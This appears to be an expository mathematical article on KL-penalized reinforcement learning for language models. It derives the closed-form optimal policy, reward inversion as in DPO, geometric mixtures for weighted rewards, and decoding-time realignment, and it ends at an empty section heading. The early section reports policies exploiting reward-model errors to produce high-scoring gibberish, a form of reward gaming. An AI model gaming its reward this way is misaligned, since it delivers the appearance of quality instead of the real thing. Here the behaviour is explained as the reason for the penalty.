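# Geometric mixtures as the optimal policy for weighted sums of rewards under a KL penalty

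## Why a KL-penalized policy has a closed-form optimum

A geometric mixture of probability distributions is their product, with each distribution raised to some exponent and the result rescaled to sum to one. Such mixtures arise in tuning language models. Developers commonly train a model to score well on some measure of quality while penalizing it for departing from the model they started with. When the penalty is a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the best possible model for a single measure has an exact formula, and the formulas for different measures combine by multiplication. A developer who has already tuned several models, each for one measure, can therefore write down the best model for a weighted sum of the measures as a geometric mixture, without further training.

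### The objective

A language model produces text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The product of these probabilities along a response is the probability of the response as a whole. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, write this out with the chain rule:

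π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) · π(y₂|y₁, x) · … · π(yₙ|y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, x)

For a fixed prompt x, the model is a probability distribution over complete responses y. In reinforcement learning, this distribution is called a policy. The notation below omits x wherever it is fixed.

A reward r(y) is a number assigned to each response y, with higher numbers for better responses. In practice it usually comes from a reward model, a second network that developers fit to people's choices between responses. A policy trained only to maximize expected reward can produce gibberish, as samples in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) show. In this experiment, the model continued passages from books, and the reward was the confidence of a classifier, trained on Amazon reviews, that the text was positive. Given a passage ending in "He had given her so much and she",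 the untuned model continued with "had no idea how to release that gift". The model tuned on reward alone wrote "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" on two separate draws. Replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which encourages variety but doesn't keep the text close to ordinary English, also produced gibberish.

The gibberish and the repetition have different causes. The gibberish arises because a classifier trained only on real reviews gives unreliable scores to strings that resemble no review, and training finds the strings it overrates most. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this exploitation of reward-model errors as the reason for the penalty. The repetition would occur even with a perfect reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) that expected reward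 is highest when all the probability is on the single best response, even if it is only slightly better than the others. They concede that one may want only the best output in translation or summarization, but they think a full distribution is useful even there because it allows a measure of the model's uncertainty.

The remedy is to keep a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model π_ref, and to charge the policy for its divergence from it:

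KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π(y) · log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

This is the average, over responses drawn from π, of the logarithm of how many times likelier the response is under π than under π_ref. It is zero only when the two distributions agree, and infinite if π ever produces a response that π_ref rules out altogether. A positive number β, the KL coefficient, sets the price of each unit. The quantity to maximize is

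J(π) = E_π[r(y)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref)

A large β keeps the policy very close to the reference, while a small β lets it exploit errors in the reward again. For Ziegler and colleagues, the penalty was also part of the task, because their human labelers judged only style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and relevant to the passage. Implementations often apply the penalty at each token and give the reward at the end of the response. The per-token penalties add up to β · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) for the whole response, so the objective is the same.

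### The optimum and its proof

Among all distributions over responses, exactly one maximizes J:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Each response keeps its reference probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, and the normalizer Z brings the total back to one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give a full proof, and it takes only a few lines. First put the penalty inside the average:

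J(π) = Σ_y π(y) · [r(y) − β · log(π(y)/π_ref(y))]

Then take −β outside the sum and write r(y)/β as the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β), so that the reward joins the reference probability in the denominator:

J(π) = −β · Σ_y π(y) · log( π(y) / (π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)) )

By the definition of π*, that denominator equals Z · π*(y). Since log Z is the same for every response, it comes out of the sum, and what remains is a KL divergence:

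J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π‖π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only at π = π*, because a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. This is Gibbs' inequality, which follows from log t ≤ t − 1, with equality only at t = 1. If we set t = π*(y)/π(y) and average over y drawn from π, the left side becomes −KL(π‖π*) and the right side is at most zero. So π* is the unique maximizer.

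The last line of the proof gives the optimal policy π*, the best attainable value, β log Z, and the exact shortfall of every other policy, β · KL(π‖π*). Tuning with a KL penalty is therefore equivalent to approximating the distribution π*, the point Korbak and colleagues emphasize most. The divergence in the shortfall is from π to π*, while the divergence in the penalty is from π to the reference policy.

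With many prompts, J is an average over prompts. We can choose the distribution for each prompt independently, so the formula holds for each prompt x, with its own Z(x).

The same result appears in physics as the Gibbs variational principle. Of all distributions over the states of a system, the one with probabilities proportional to exp(−energy/temperature) has the lowest free energy, which is average energy minus temperature times entropy. If reward is negative energy, β is temperature and the reference is uniform, the two results are the same up to a constant. The result was later used in control theory. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) traces its use of the result to control as inference, which treats choosing good actions as statistical inference. That line of work runs from Dayan and Hinton in 1997 through Toussaint and Storkey in 2006 to a tutorial by Levine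 in 2018. In this view, π_ref is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and π* is the posterior given by Bayes' rule. Jaques and colleagues applied the penalty to sequence-generating networks in 2017, under the name KL-control. Ziegler and colleagues adopted it from them for learning from human preferences, and stated the formula for the optimum in passing.

### All distributions, and what a network can reach

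The proof takes the maximum over all distributions. A network with a fixed set of parameters shared across prompts can represent only some of these distributions, and Korbak and colleagues note that π* may not be one of them. Computing π* and sampling from it directly is also impractical, because Z is a sum over all possible responses. Ziegler and colleagues worked with continuations of 24 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257, which allows about 10¹¹³ possible responses. Developers therefore usually try to approximate π* by training a network with reinforcement learning.

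Ziegler and colleagues measured how close a trained policy comes to this optimum in the one experiment where they knew the reward exactly. They estimated the reward that the optimal policy would obtain at a given divergence by drawing many continuations from the reference model and reweighting them by exp(r/β). A policy with 124 million parameters fell well short of that reward after 2 million training continuations, the number in their main experiments, though longer training closed most of the gap. The estimate required too much computation for policies further from the reference, so the check covers only mild tuning. They also found that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at very different divergences from the reference. Since the optimum for a given reward and β is unique, some of those runs must have missed it, unless their reward models also differed.

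Later work by Hwang and colleagues uses this reweighting as a sampling method and leaves the language model unchanged. The method runs many copies of the model in parallel and repeatedly discards the less promising runs and duplicates the better ones, using a small network that predicts future reward to compare them. With exact predictions and enough copies, the surviving runs approximate draws from π*.

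### Reading the reward off the policy

The formula also works backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = β · log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β · log Z

The first term is β times the log ratio of the two models, which we can compute by evaluating both. The second is unknown in practice, but it is the same for all responses to a given prompt, so it doesn't affect the optimal policy. Adding a constant c to the reward of every response to one prompt raises J by the same amount for every policy (c times the prompt's probability), so the best policy stays the best. In the formula, the factor exp(c/β) appears in both the numerator and Z, and cancels. Rafailov and colleagues prove this as a lemma. They add that, if π_ref gives every response nonzero probability, each family of rewards that differ only by per-prompt constants has exactly one member that equals β times a log ratio.

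An optimal policy, its reference policy and β together therefore determine the differences in reward between responses to the same prompt, which are all that matters for choosing among them. We cannot use the log ratios to tell whether the best answer to one question deserves a higher reward than the best answer to another. If β is unknown, the log ratios determine the reward differences within each prompt only up to a positive scale factor shared by all prompts.

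Rafailov and colleagues used this closed form to develop a training method called direct preference optimization (DPO). In the Bradley-Terry model, the usual statistical model of human choices, the probability that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so log Z cancels, and a developer can fit the policy directly to the recorded preferences without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) presents the closed form as the key idea behind DPO.

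The inversion also makes imperfect training less of a concern. Any policy π that gives every response some probability is exactly optimal for the reward β · log(π/π_ref). A network that stops short of π* is therefore optimal for a slightly different reward from the intended one, so we can treat the training error as an error in the reward.

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, apply the same two-way correspondence to several policies that share the same reference and the same β. This lets them express the optimum for a weighted sum of rewards in terms of the tuned models alone.

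### An example with four responses

Suppose a prompt has only four possible responses, A, B, C and D, that β = 1, and that there are two rewards, r_1 and r_2. The rewards are easiest to specify by their exponentials, because these multiply the reference probabilities.

| Response | π_ref | exp(r_1) | exp(r_2) | π_1 | π_2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 16 | 1 | 0.676 | 0.042 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 16 | 0.042 | 0.676 |
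| C | 0.2 | 9 | 9 | 0.254 | 0.254 |
| D | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0.028 | 0.028 |

For r_1, the products of the second and third columns are 4.8, 0.3, 1.8 and 0.2. Their sum is Z = 7.1, and dividing each product by Z gives π_1, the single-objective policy for r_1. The second reward swaps the roles of A and B, so π_2 is π_1 with the entries for A and B swapped, and its Z is also 7.1.

The rewards are the logarithms, so r_1 is 2.77 for A, 2.20 for C and zero for B and D. Under π_1 the expected reward is 2.43 and the divergence from the reference is 0.47, so J = 1.96, which equals log 7.1. A policy that always answers A has a reward of 2.77 and a divergence of log(1/0.3) = 1.20, so its J is 1.57. The reference model has zero divergence, so its J is its expected reward, 1.27. These two values of J are below the optimum by 0.39 and 0.69, which equal the two policies' KL divergences from π_1.

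Adding log Z = 1.96 to each log ratio of π_1 to π_ref recovers the reward r_1. The log ratios are 0.81, −1.96, 0.24 and −1.96, which gives rewards of 2.77, 0, 2.20 and 0.

Setting β = 1 keeps the numbers readable and the tuned policy fairly close to the reference policy. Ziegler and colleagues used β = 0.1 in one of their summarization tasks, with the reward scaled to a variance of one. At that setting, the optimal policy multiplies a response's odds against one that scores a standard deviation lower by e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

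C is the response that does well under both rewards, with a factor of 9 each time, but neither policy makes it the most likely response. Each gives it a probability of 0.254, only a little more than its 0.2 in the reference model, because in each case a response with a factor of 16 gets most of the probability.

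## Two rewards with weights that sum to one

Each of the policies π_1 and π_2 is optimal for one reward. A developer who cares about both rewards can give r_1 a weight w_1 and r_2 a weight w_2, with both weights positive and w_1 + w_2 = 1, and look for the policy π_w that is optimal for the combined reward

r_w(y) = w_1 · r_1(y) + w_2 · r_2(y)

under the same KL penalty. The direct way to find π_w is to tune another model on r_w, and to do so again whenever the weights change. Shi and colleagues argue that this is impractical, because a developer usually has fewer than five rewards, while different users may want any number of different weightings. The closed form makes one tuned model per reward enough.

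### The derivation

The combined reward is a reward like any other, so its optimal policy is

π_w(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( w_1 r_1(y)/β + w_2 r_2(y)/β ) / Z_w

where Z_w is the normalizer. The developer may not have the rewards to hand, but the tuned policies determine them up to a constant. For i = 1 and i = 2,

r_i(y)/β = log(π_i(y)/π_ref(y)) + log Z_i

This step uses the single β. The formula for π_w contains r_i divided by the β of the new objective, while the log ratio of π_i equals r_i divided by the β of the old one (up to the constant). We can substitute one for the other only because the two coefficients are equal. Multiplying by w_i and taking exponentials gives

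exp( w_i r_i(y)/β ) = Z_i^{w_i} · (π_i(y)/π_ref(y))^{w_i}

and putting both of these factors into the formula for π_w gives

π_w(y) = π_ref(y) · (π_1(y)/π_ref(y))^{w_1} · (π_2(y)/π_ref(y))^{w_2} · Z_1^{w_1} Z_2^{w_2} / Z_w

A reference probability now appears in three places: in the new objective and in the log ratio of each tuned policy. The next step uses the shared reference. Since all three are the same model, their powers combine:

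π_w(y) = π_ref(y)^{1 − w_1 − w_2} · π_1(y)^{w_1} · π_2(y)^{w_2} · Z_1^{w_1} Z_2^{w_2} / Z_w

The weights sum to one, so the exponent of π_ref is zero and the reference drops out; with any other total, some power of it would remain. The factor made of Z's is the same for every response, so all it does is normalize. The result is

π_w(y) = π_1(y)^{w_1} · π_2(y)^{w_2} / Z, where Z = Σ_y π_1(y)^{w_1} · π_2(y)^{w_2}

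We can compute π_w from the two tuned policies and the weights, without the rewards, β, or the reference model. The reference still influences the result, because each tuned policy contains π_ref as a factor. The mixture raises one of these factors to the power w_1 and the other to the power w_2. Because the weights sum to one, the two factors multiply to π_ref, as the closed form requires.

With M rewards the argument is the same. Each reward contributes a factor (π_i/π_ref)^{w_i}, the exponent of the reference is 1 − Σ_i w_i = 0, and

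π_w(y) = Π_i π_i(y)^{w_i} / Z, where Z = Σ_y Π_i π_i(y)^{w_i}

Computing this Z is as impractical as before, but comparing two responses y and y′ doesn't require it:

π_w(y)/π_w(y′) = Π_i ( π_i(y)/π_i(y′) )^{w_i}

The odds between two responses under the mixture are therefore the weighted geometric mean of their odds under the tuned policies.

The product form depends on the penalty being KL(π‖π_ref). Shi and colleagues derive the optimum for a wider family of penalties, each of which averages some convex function of π/π_ref over responses from the reference. Suppose, for example, that the penalty is the KL divergence in the other direction, KL(π_ref‖π). Their formula then becomes

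1/π_w(y) = w_1/π_1(y) + w_2/π_2(y) + c/π_ref(y)

where the constant c makes the probabilities add up to one. This is a weighted harmonic mean with a correction, and the correction vanishes only if π_1 and π_2 are equal. Under the usual penalty the normalizing constant multiplies the probabilities, so it leaves no trace of the reference behind. Here it multiplies 1/π_ref, and the developer has to keep the reference model.

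### The closest policy to all the others

A second proof shows in what sense the mixture is a compromise. For each single reward, the value of any policy π is

J_i(π) = β log Z_i − β KL(π‖π_i)

Take the weighted average of J_1 and J_2. The rewards combine into r_w, and the penalty β KL(π‖π_ref) appears with total weight w_1 + w_2 = 1, so the average is exactly J_w(π), the objective for the combined reward. Hence

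J_w(π) = β · Σ_i w_i log Z_i − β · Σ_i w_i KL(π‖π_i)

The first sum doesn't depend on π. Maximizing the combined objective therefore means minimizing the weighted average of the divergences from π to the single-objective policies. Writing out the logarithms shows where the minimum lies:

Σ_i w_i KL(π‖π_i) = Σ_y π(y) · log( π(y) / Π_i π_i(y)^{w_i} ) = KL(π‖π_w) − log Z

The average is smallest when π = π_w, where it equals −log Z. Divergences are never negative, so log Z is at most zero.

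Research on combining probability distributions studies the same minimization without a reward. *ScoreFusion* (2024), which uses it to combine generative models, calls it the KL barycenter problem (a barycenter is a weighted center of several points) and notes that it is strictly convex, so it has at most one solution. For Gaussian distributions, the solution is called the Kullback-Leibler average. *Fixed-point iterations for several dissimilarity measure barycenters in the Gaussian case* (2022) compares barycenters under several dissimilarity measures. Its authors know of a complete closed form in the Gaussian case only for the two directions of KL.

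The mixture also has a guarantee relative to distributions that played no part in making it. For any distribution ν over responses,

KL(ν‖π_w) = Σ_i w_i KL(ν‖π_i) + log Z

Because log Z is at most zero, the divergence from ν to the mixture is no greater than the average divergence from ν to the tuned policies. *Wasserstein Barycenter Model Ensembling* (2019) proves an inequality of this kind for geometric means, with ν as an "oracle" that gives the correct answer. One of the tuned policies may still be closer to ν than the mixture is.

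### Geometric and arithmetic mixtures

The direction of the divergence decides what kind of mixture comes out. Suppose we minimize Σ_i w_i KL(π_i‖π) instead. With π_a(y) = Σ_i w_i π_i(y) for the arithmetic mixture, this average splits into two parts:

Σ_i w_i KL(π_i‖π) = Σ_i w_i KL(π_i‖π_a) + KL(π_a‖π)

Only the last term depends on π, and it is zero at π = π_a. *Dictionary Learning and Sparse Coding on Statistical Manifolds* (2018) reaches the same conclusion with a Lagrange multiplier.

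KL(π‖π_i) averages over responses drawn from π, so it is large when π often gives responses that are rare under π_i. To keep it small for every i, π must favor responses that have a fair probability under all the tuned policies. KL(π_i‖π) averages over responses drawn from π_i and is large when π seldom gives responses that are common under π_i, so π keeps it small by covering everything that any of the tuned policies produces. If a response has probability 0.2 under π_1 and one in a million under π_2, the arithmetic mixture with equal weights gives it probability 0.1, while the geometric mixture gives it 0.00045 before normalization.

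In the example with four responses, both rewards have the same normalizer, 7.1. At equal weights, √(π_1 · π_2) is 1.2/7.1 for each of A and B, 1.8/7.1 for C and 0.2/7.1 for D. These values sum to Z = 4.4/7.1 ≈ 0.62, and dividing them by Z gives the geometric mixture.

| | Geometric mixture | Arithmetic mixture |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.273 | 0.359 |
| B | 0.273 | 0.359 |
| C | 0.409 | 0.254 |
| D | 0.045 | 0.028 |
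| Expected combined reward | 1.655 | 1.553 |
| KL(π‖π_ref) | 0.173 | 0.134 |
| J_w | 1.482 | 1.419 |
| Average of KL(π‖π_i) | 0.478 | 0.541 |
| Average of KL(π_i‖π) | 0.400 | 0.337 |

With equal weights, C is the most likely response under the geometric mixture, although it comes second under both π_1 and π_2. Its odds against A are 0.375 under π_1 and 6 under π_2, and the geometric mean of these is 1.5. C stays ahead of A as long as 16^{w_1} < 6, which means w_1 < 0.646. By symmetry, it stays ahead of B as long as w_1 > 0.354.

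The arithmetic mixture gives C the same probability, 0.254, as π_1 and π_2 do. To sample from the mixture, a developer flips a coin and samples a response from π_1 or π_2, so most responses are A or B, each of which scores very well on one reward and zero on the other. The mixture is still a better policy for the combined reward than either π_1 or π_2. Both have a J_w of 1.081, below the untuned reference model's 1.271, so someone who values the two rewards equally would do better with the untuned model than with one tuned for a single reward.

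### The reward for which an arithmetic mixture is optimal

The arithmetic mixture is optimal for the reward that we can read off it, which is, up to a constant,

r_a(y) = β log(π_a(y)/π_ref(y)) = β log Σ_i (w_i/Z_i) · exp(r_i(y)/β)

This is a soft maximum. When β is small compared with the differences between the rewards, the largest exponential dominates the sum, so a response needs to do well on only one reward. In the example, a soft maximum with equal weights (and without the division by Z_i, which is the same for both rewards here) gives A and B a reward of log 8.5 = 2.14 each, and C a reward of log 9 = 2.20. The weighted sum gives A and B only log 4 = 1.39.

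Control theorists have used the soft maximum to combine tasks. In linearly solvable control, a controller incurs a KL penalty for departing from the system's natural motion. *Compositionality of Linearly Solvable Optimal Control in Networked Multi-Agent Systems* (Song, Wan and colleagues, 2020) considers tasks that differ only in the cost of the final state, such as a drone's deliveries to different warehouses. If a new task's final cost is the negative logarithm of a weighted sum of the existing tasks' exp(−cost), its optimal controller is an arithmetic mixture of the existing tasks' optimal controllers. In discrete time, each controller's mixture weight is proportional to its task's weight times that task's normalizer at the current state.

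The normalizers create a difficulty for language models when rewards are combined by a soft maximum, β log Σ_i v_i exp(r_i/β). The optimal policy is then a mixture in which π_i has weight proportional to v_i Z_i(x), and Z_i(x) varies with the prompt. Adding a positive constant to r_1 for one prompt leaves π_1 unchanged but shifts the optimal policy for the soft maximum toward π_1 on that prompt. The optimal policy for the weighted sum doesn't change. The tuned policies are therefore enough to find the optimum for the weighted sum, but not for a soft maximum of the original rewards.

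### The cost of compromise

At the optimum, the formula for J_w in terms of divergences becomes

J_w(π_w) = Σ_i w_i J_i(π_i) + β log Σ_y Π_i π_i(y)^{w_i}

The first term is the weighted average of the best values attainable for the separate rewards. A developer could reach it only by using a different policy for each reward. The size of the second term, β log Z, is how much value is lost by using one policy for all the rewards.

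Hölder's inequality also shows that this term is never above zero. *Mutual Information Constrained Chernoff Bottleneck* (2026) states it as follows: for nonnegative numbers a_y and b_y, and p, q > 1 with 1/p + 1/q = 1,

Σ_y a_y b_y ≤ (Σ_y a_y^p)^{1/p} · (Σ_y b_y^q)^{1/q}

In Hölder's inequality, let a_y = π_1(y)^{w_1}, b_y = π_2(y)^{w_2}, p = 1/w_1 and q = 1/w_2. The left side is then Z, and the right side is one because both of its sums are sums of probabilities. Equality requires a_y^p and b_y^q to be proportional, and since both are probability distributions, they must be equal. Compromise therefore involves no loss only when the two policies are the same, that is, when the rewards differ only by a constant for each prompt. For more than two policies, the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means gives the same bound, because Π_i π_i(y)^{w_i} is at most Σ_i w_i π_i(y) for each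 response, and the latter sums to one over all responses.

In the example, the optimum is log 7.1 = 1.96 for each reward separately and log 4.4 = 1.48 for the combined reward, a loss of log(7.1/4.4) = 0.48. By symmetry, the loss is the same on both rewards, so π_w has a value of 1.48 on each. For comparison, π_2 has a value of only 0.20 on r_1. With unequal weights or less symmetrical policies, the losses on the two rewards can differ. The loss on r_i is β KL(π_w‖π_i), and the weighted average of these losses is the total loss.

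The gap in optimal value depends on β in two ways, since β multiplies the logarithm and also determines how far apart the tuned policies are. If β is very large, all the policies are close to the reference and the gap is close to zero. As β goes to zero, each optimal value approaches the highest reward available. In the example, the average of the separate maxima is 2.77 and the highest combined reward is 2.20, for response C, so the gap approaches 0.58.

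For two policies, −log Z is a standard quantity in information theory. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) gives the Rényi divergence of order α between distributions P and Q on a finite set as

D_α(P‖Q) = (1/(α − 1)) · log Σ_y P(y)^α Q(y)^{1 − α}

so −log Z equals w_2 times the Rényi divergence of order w_1 from π_1 to π_2. The divergence is symmetric at order 1/2, where the two weights are equal. *Information divergences of Markov chains and their applications* (2023) proves for Markov chains that the smallest weighted average of two KL divergences is a Rényi divergence multiplied by one minus its order, which is the same relation.

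The largest value of −log Z over all weightings is the Chernoff information between the two policies. Statisticians use it to bound how often an observer errs when guessing which of two distributions produced a sample, so the compromise loses more when the policies' responses are easier to tell apart. *Tight Bounds for Symmetric Divergence Measures and a New Inequality Relating f-Divergences* (2015) shows that the Chernoff information is at least −½ log(1 − ε²), and that this bound can be attained, where ε is the total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability). In the example ε = 0.63, so the Chernoff information must be at least 0.26. Its actual value is 0.48, reached at equal weights because the two rewards mirror each other.

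Although the mixture π_w falls short of the best value of each objective, no other policy is better on both. If some policy had a higher J_1 than π_w and at least as high a J_2, it would also have a higher weighted average, and π_w already has the highest. As w_1 goes from zero to one, π_w therefore moves from π_2 to π_1 through policies where neither objective can be raised without lowering the other. Because J_1 and J_2 are concave in π, every policy with this property lies on this path. This holds for the penalized values and doesn't imply that each mixture gives the best trade between the raw rewards at every distance from the reference.

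### Imperfect tuned policies

The derivation assumes that π_1 and π_2 are optimal. If they are imperfectly tuned, the mixture is still exactly optimal, but for the weighted sum of the slightly different rewards that their log ratios to the reference define. Shi and colleagues bound the loss on the intended rewards. If, for every response, each actual policy's log probability is within L of the true optimum's, and the KL divergences from the reference to all these policies are at most C, then the mixture falls short of the best attainable value by at most 2 · exp(C) · L.

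The shortfall formula gives a simpler bound. The weighted sum of the log probabilities is off by at most L, and so is the logarithm of the normalizer. The mixture's log probabilities are therefore off by at most 2L, and the shortfall, which is β times a KL divergence, is at most 2βL. Both bounds require the tuned policies to be accurate on every possible response. Training samples only a tiny fraction of the responses, so it gives little assurance of that. The bounds show that small errors in the policies stay small when we mix them, but not how large the errors are in practice.

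### From robot control to language models

Geometric mixtures are much older than language models, and statisticians call them logarithmic opinion pools. They were applied to weighted sums of rewards in maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, where an agent maximizes reward plus α times the entropy of its policy. Up to a constant, the entropy term is a KL penalty with coefficient α and a uniform reference distribution, so agents trained on different tasks in the same environment share the same coefficient and reference. The soft Q-function Q(s, a) is the expected reward and future entropy after taking action a in state s, and the optimal policy gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q/α). Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues (2018), in *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, combined tasks by averaging their soft Q-functions.

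Haarnoja and colleagues described their method as combining tasks as "X and Y", whereas the soft maximum, which Todorov had studied earlier, combines them as "X or Y". They considered "and" more useful for robots because robot tasks often consist of several requirements. In a simulation, they trained one policy to push a cylinder to a given horizontal position and another to push it to a given vertical position. A policy built from these two pushed the cylinder to the point that matched both positions, although one of the original policies never brought it near there. Across the three targets they tried, the average distance from the goal was 0.09 to 0.15 for policies built this way and 0.11 to 0.18 for policies trained directly on the combined task, but the spread within each condition was often about as large as the average.

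They then trained one policy to stack Lego blocks with a real robot arm and another to avoid an obstacle. With the obstacle in place, the stacking policy succeeded in three of ten attempts and hit the obstacle every time. The avoidance policy never stacked the blocks. The combined policy avoided the obstacle and stacked the blocks in all ten attempts. These results support the method more than the theory behind it, because in the simulation averaging also worked reasonably well for a deterministic algorithm that their analysis doesn't cover. If two fully deterministic policies choose different responses, their product is zero everywhere and the geometric mixture doesn't exist.

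Averaging Q-functions is exact when a task consists of a single action, because Q is then simply the reward. Over several steps, the average is too high. Q_1 is calculated for an agent that goes on to follow π_1, and Q_2 for one that goes on to follow π_2, but one agent can't do both. Haarnoja and colleagues proved that the average is never below the true Q-function for the combined task, and bounded the excess in terms of the Rényi divergences of order 1/2 between the policies in later states. In *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction*, Hunt, Barreto and colleagues (2019) noted that the averaged Q-function gives the product of the two policies, showed tasks on which this product performs poorly, and derived the exact correction. The correction adds up the loss from compromising between the policies over the rest of the episode, using the logarithm of ∫ π_1^b π_2^{1−b} at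 each step, where b is the weight on the first task. It is considerably harder to learn with more than two tasks.

The same correction matters for text, which a model produces one token at a time. The exact mixture over whole responses has next-token probabilities

π_w(y_t|y_{<t}) ∝ π_1(y_t|y_{<t})^{w_1} · π_2(y_t|y_{<t})^{w_2} · O(y_{≤t})

where y_{<t} is the text so far, y_{≤t} is that text with the new token added, and O(y_{≤t}) is the sum, over all possible continuations, of the product of their probabilities under the two policies, each raised to its weight. O is one if the policies agree about everything that can follow, and smaller if they do not.

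Suppose that in the example A and B begin with the token x, and C and D with the token y. Both tuned policies give x a probability of 0.718. After x, π_1 almost always continues to A and π_2 to B, so O is 0.47. After y, the policies agree, so O is 1. Including O reduces the probability of x to 0.545, as in the geometric mixture. Without O, the probability of x stays at 0.718, and combining the policies token by token produces A, B, C and D with probabilities 0.359, 0.359, 0.254 and 0.028. By coincidence, this is the arithmetic mixture, so C loses the advantage it has in the geometric mixture. Practical methods for language models leave O out because computing it requires a sum over all continuations. Shi and colleagues list this mismatch between tokens and whole responses among the limitations of their method.

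*An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) treats the difference in log probability between a tuned model and its base model as a reward. It proposes adding a weighted sum of such differences to the base model's log probabilities when the model is used, for example to adjust the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. If all the models share one base and the weights sum to one, the result is the geometric mixture of the tuned models. The paper is mainly about combining models of different sizes.

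Liu and colleagues derived the formula for any number of rewards in an appendix in 2024. They allowed the coefficients to be any real numbers and gave the reference model an exponent of one minus their sum, so the reference cancels when the coefficients sum to one. In the same year, Shi and colleagues required the weights to sum to one but covered the wider family of penalties, and they based a decoding method on the product of next-token probabilities. They credit Liu and colleagues with suggesting a special case of the method. They also say they were the first to decode successfully toward several objectives at once, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier claim by Mitchell and colleagues to adjust helpfulness and harmlessness at test time.

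## One aligned model mixed with its reference

Developers rarely know in advance how strong the KL penalty should be, so they usually tune a separate model for every value of β they want to compare. Liu and colleagues showed that one tuned model, which they call the aligned model, is enough in principle, because the optimal policy for any other coefficient is a geometric mixture of that model and its reference. Their method is named decoding-time realignment (DeRa) because the adjustment happens during decoding, when a model produces text.

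### Changing λ is the same as changing β

Let π_1 be optimal for r_1 at coefficient β, and let λ be a positive number. The optimum for the same reward at coefficient β/λ is

π_λ(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( λ r_1(y)/β ) / Z_λ

The factor exp(r_1(y)/β) equals π_1(y)/π_ref(y) times a constant. Raising it to the power λ and collecting the powers of π_ref gives

π_λ(y) = π_ref(y)^{1−λ} · π_1(y)^λ / Z, where Z = Σ_y π_ref(y)^{1−λ} · π_1(y)^λ

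The constant again disappears into the normalizer, and a developer needs β only to know which coefficient the mixture corresponds to.

Dividing the coefficient by λ has the same effect on the optimum as multiplying the reward by λ, because λ r_1 − β KL equals λ times r_1 − (β/λ) KL. The mixture is therefore the optimum for a weighted sum with a single reward and total weight W = λ, and the reference keeps the residual exponent 1 − λ. When λ is between 0 and 1, we can also read it as a mixture for two rewards whose weights sum to one. The reference is the optimal policy for a reward of zero on every response, so π_λ is optimal for λ · r_1 + (1 − λ) · 0. In *Learning beyond Teacher*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) call the case of λ between 0 and 1 "reward interpolation" and the case of λ above 1 "reward extrapolation".

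At λ = 0 the KL coefficient is infinite and the mixture is the reference. Between 0 and 1 the coefficient is larger than β, so the policy stays closer to the reference than π_1 does. At λ = 1 the coefficient equals β, as in the original training, and the mixture is π_1. Above 1 the coefficient is smaller than β and the exponent of the reference is negative, so the mixture divides by a power of the reference probability. The optimum changes smoothly as λ passes 1.

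In the example with four responses, β = 1 and r_1 is highest for A and second highest for C. Mixing π_1 with the reference gives the following policies.

| λ | Coefficient | A | B | C | D | Expected r_1 | KL from π_ref |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 1.27 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.522 | 0.130 | 0.261 | 0.087 | 2.02 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.676 | 0.042 | 0.254 | 0.028 | 2.43 | 0.47 |
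| 2 | 0.5 | 0.821 | 0.003 | 0.173 | 0.002 | 2.66 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.998 | 0.000 | 0.002 | 0.000 | 2.77 | 1.19 |

The probability of C rises at first and then falls. Differentiating log π_λ(y) with respect to λ shows why:

d log π_λ(y)/dλ = ( r_1(y) − E_{π_λ}[r_1] ) / β

A response gains probability as long as its reward is above the policy's current average. The reward of C is 2.20, and the average passes that figure at about λ = 0.67, where the probability of C peaks at 0.265. From then on C loses probability to A. With a finite set of responses, the best one ends up with all the probability as λ grows. (Over an unlimited set, the normalizer can become infinite at large λ.)

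The expected reward never falls as λ rises, since its derivative is the variance of the reward under π_λ divided by β. Each π_λ has the highest expected reward of any policy that diverges no further from the reference, because a policy with more reward at the same or lower divergence would score higher on the objective that π_λ maximizes. Varying λ therefore traces the whole trade-off between reward and divergence.

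Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models*, liken λ to the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. But sampling from π_1 at temperature 1/λ raises π_1 alone to the power λ. When λ is above 1, this amplifies differences in the reference's probabilities as well as the effect of the reward. B and D have the same reward, so the mixture keeps their odds at 3 to 2 for every λ. Sampling from π_1 at temperature 1/2 (λ = 2) changes those odds to 9 to 4.

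All of this assumes that π_1 is optimal. If its log probability for some response is off by e, the mixture's is off by λe, apart from the change in the normalizer. Interpolation shrinks training errors, while extrapolation to λ = 5 multiplies them by five.

### Mixing the models at each token

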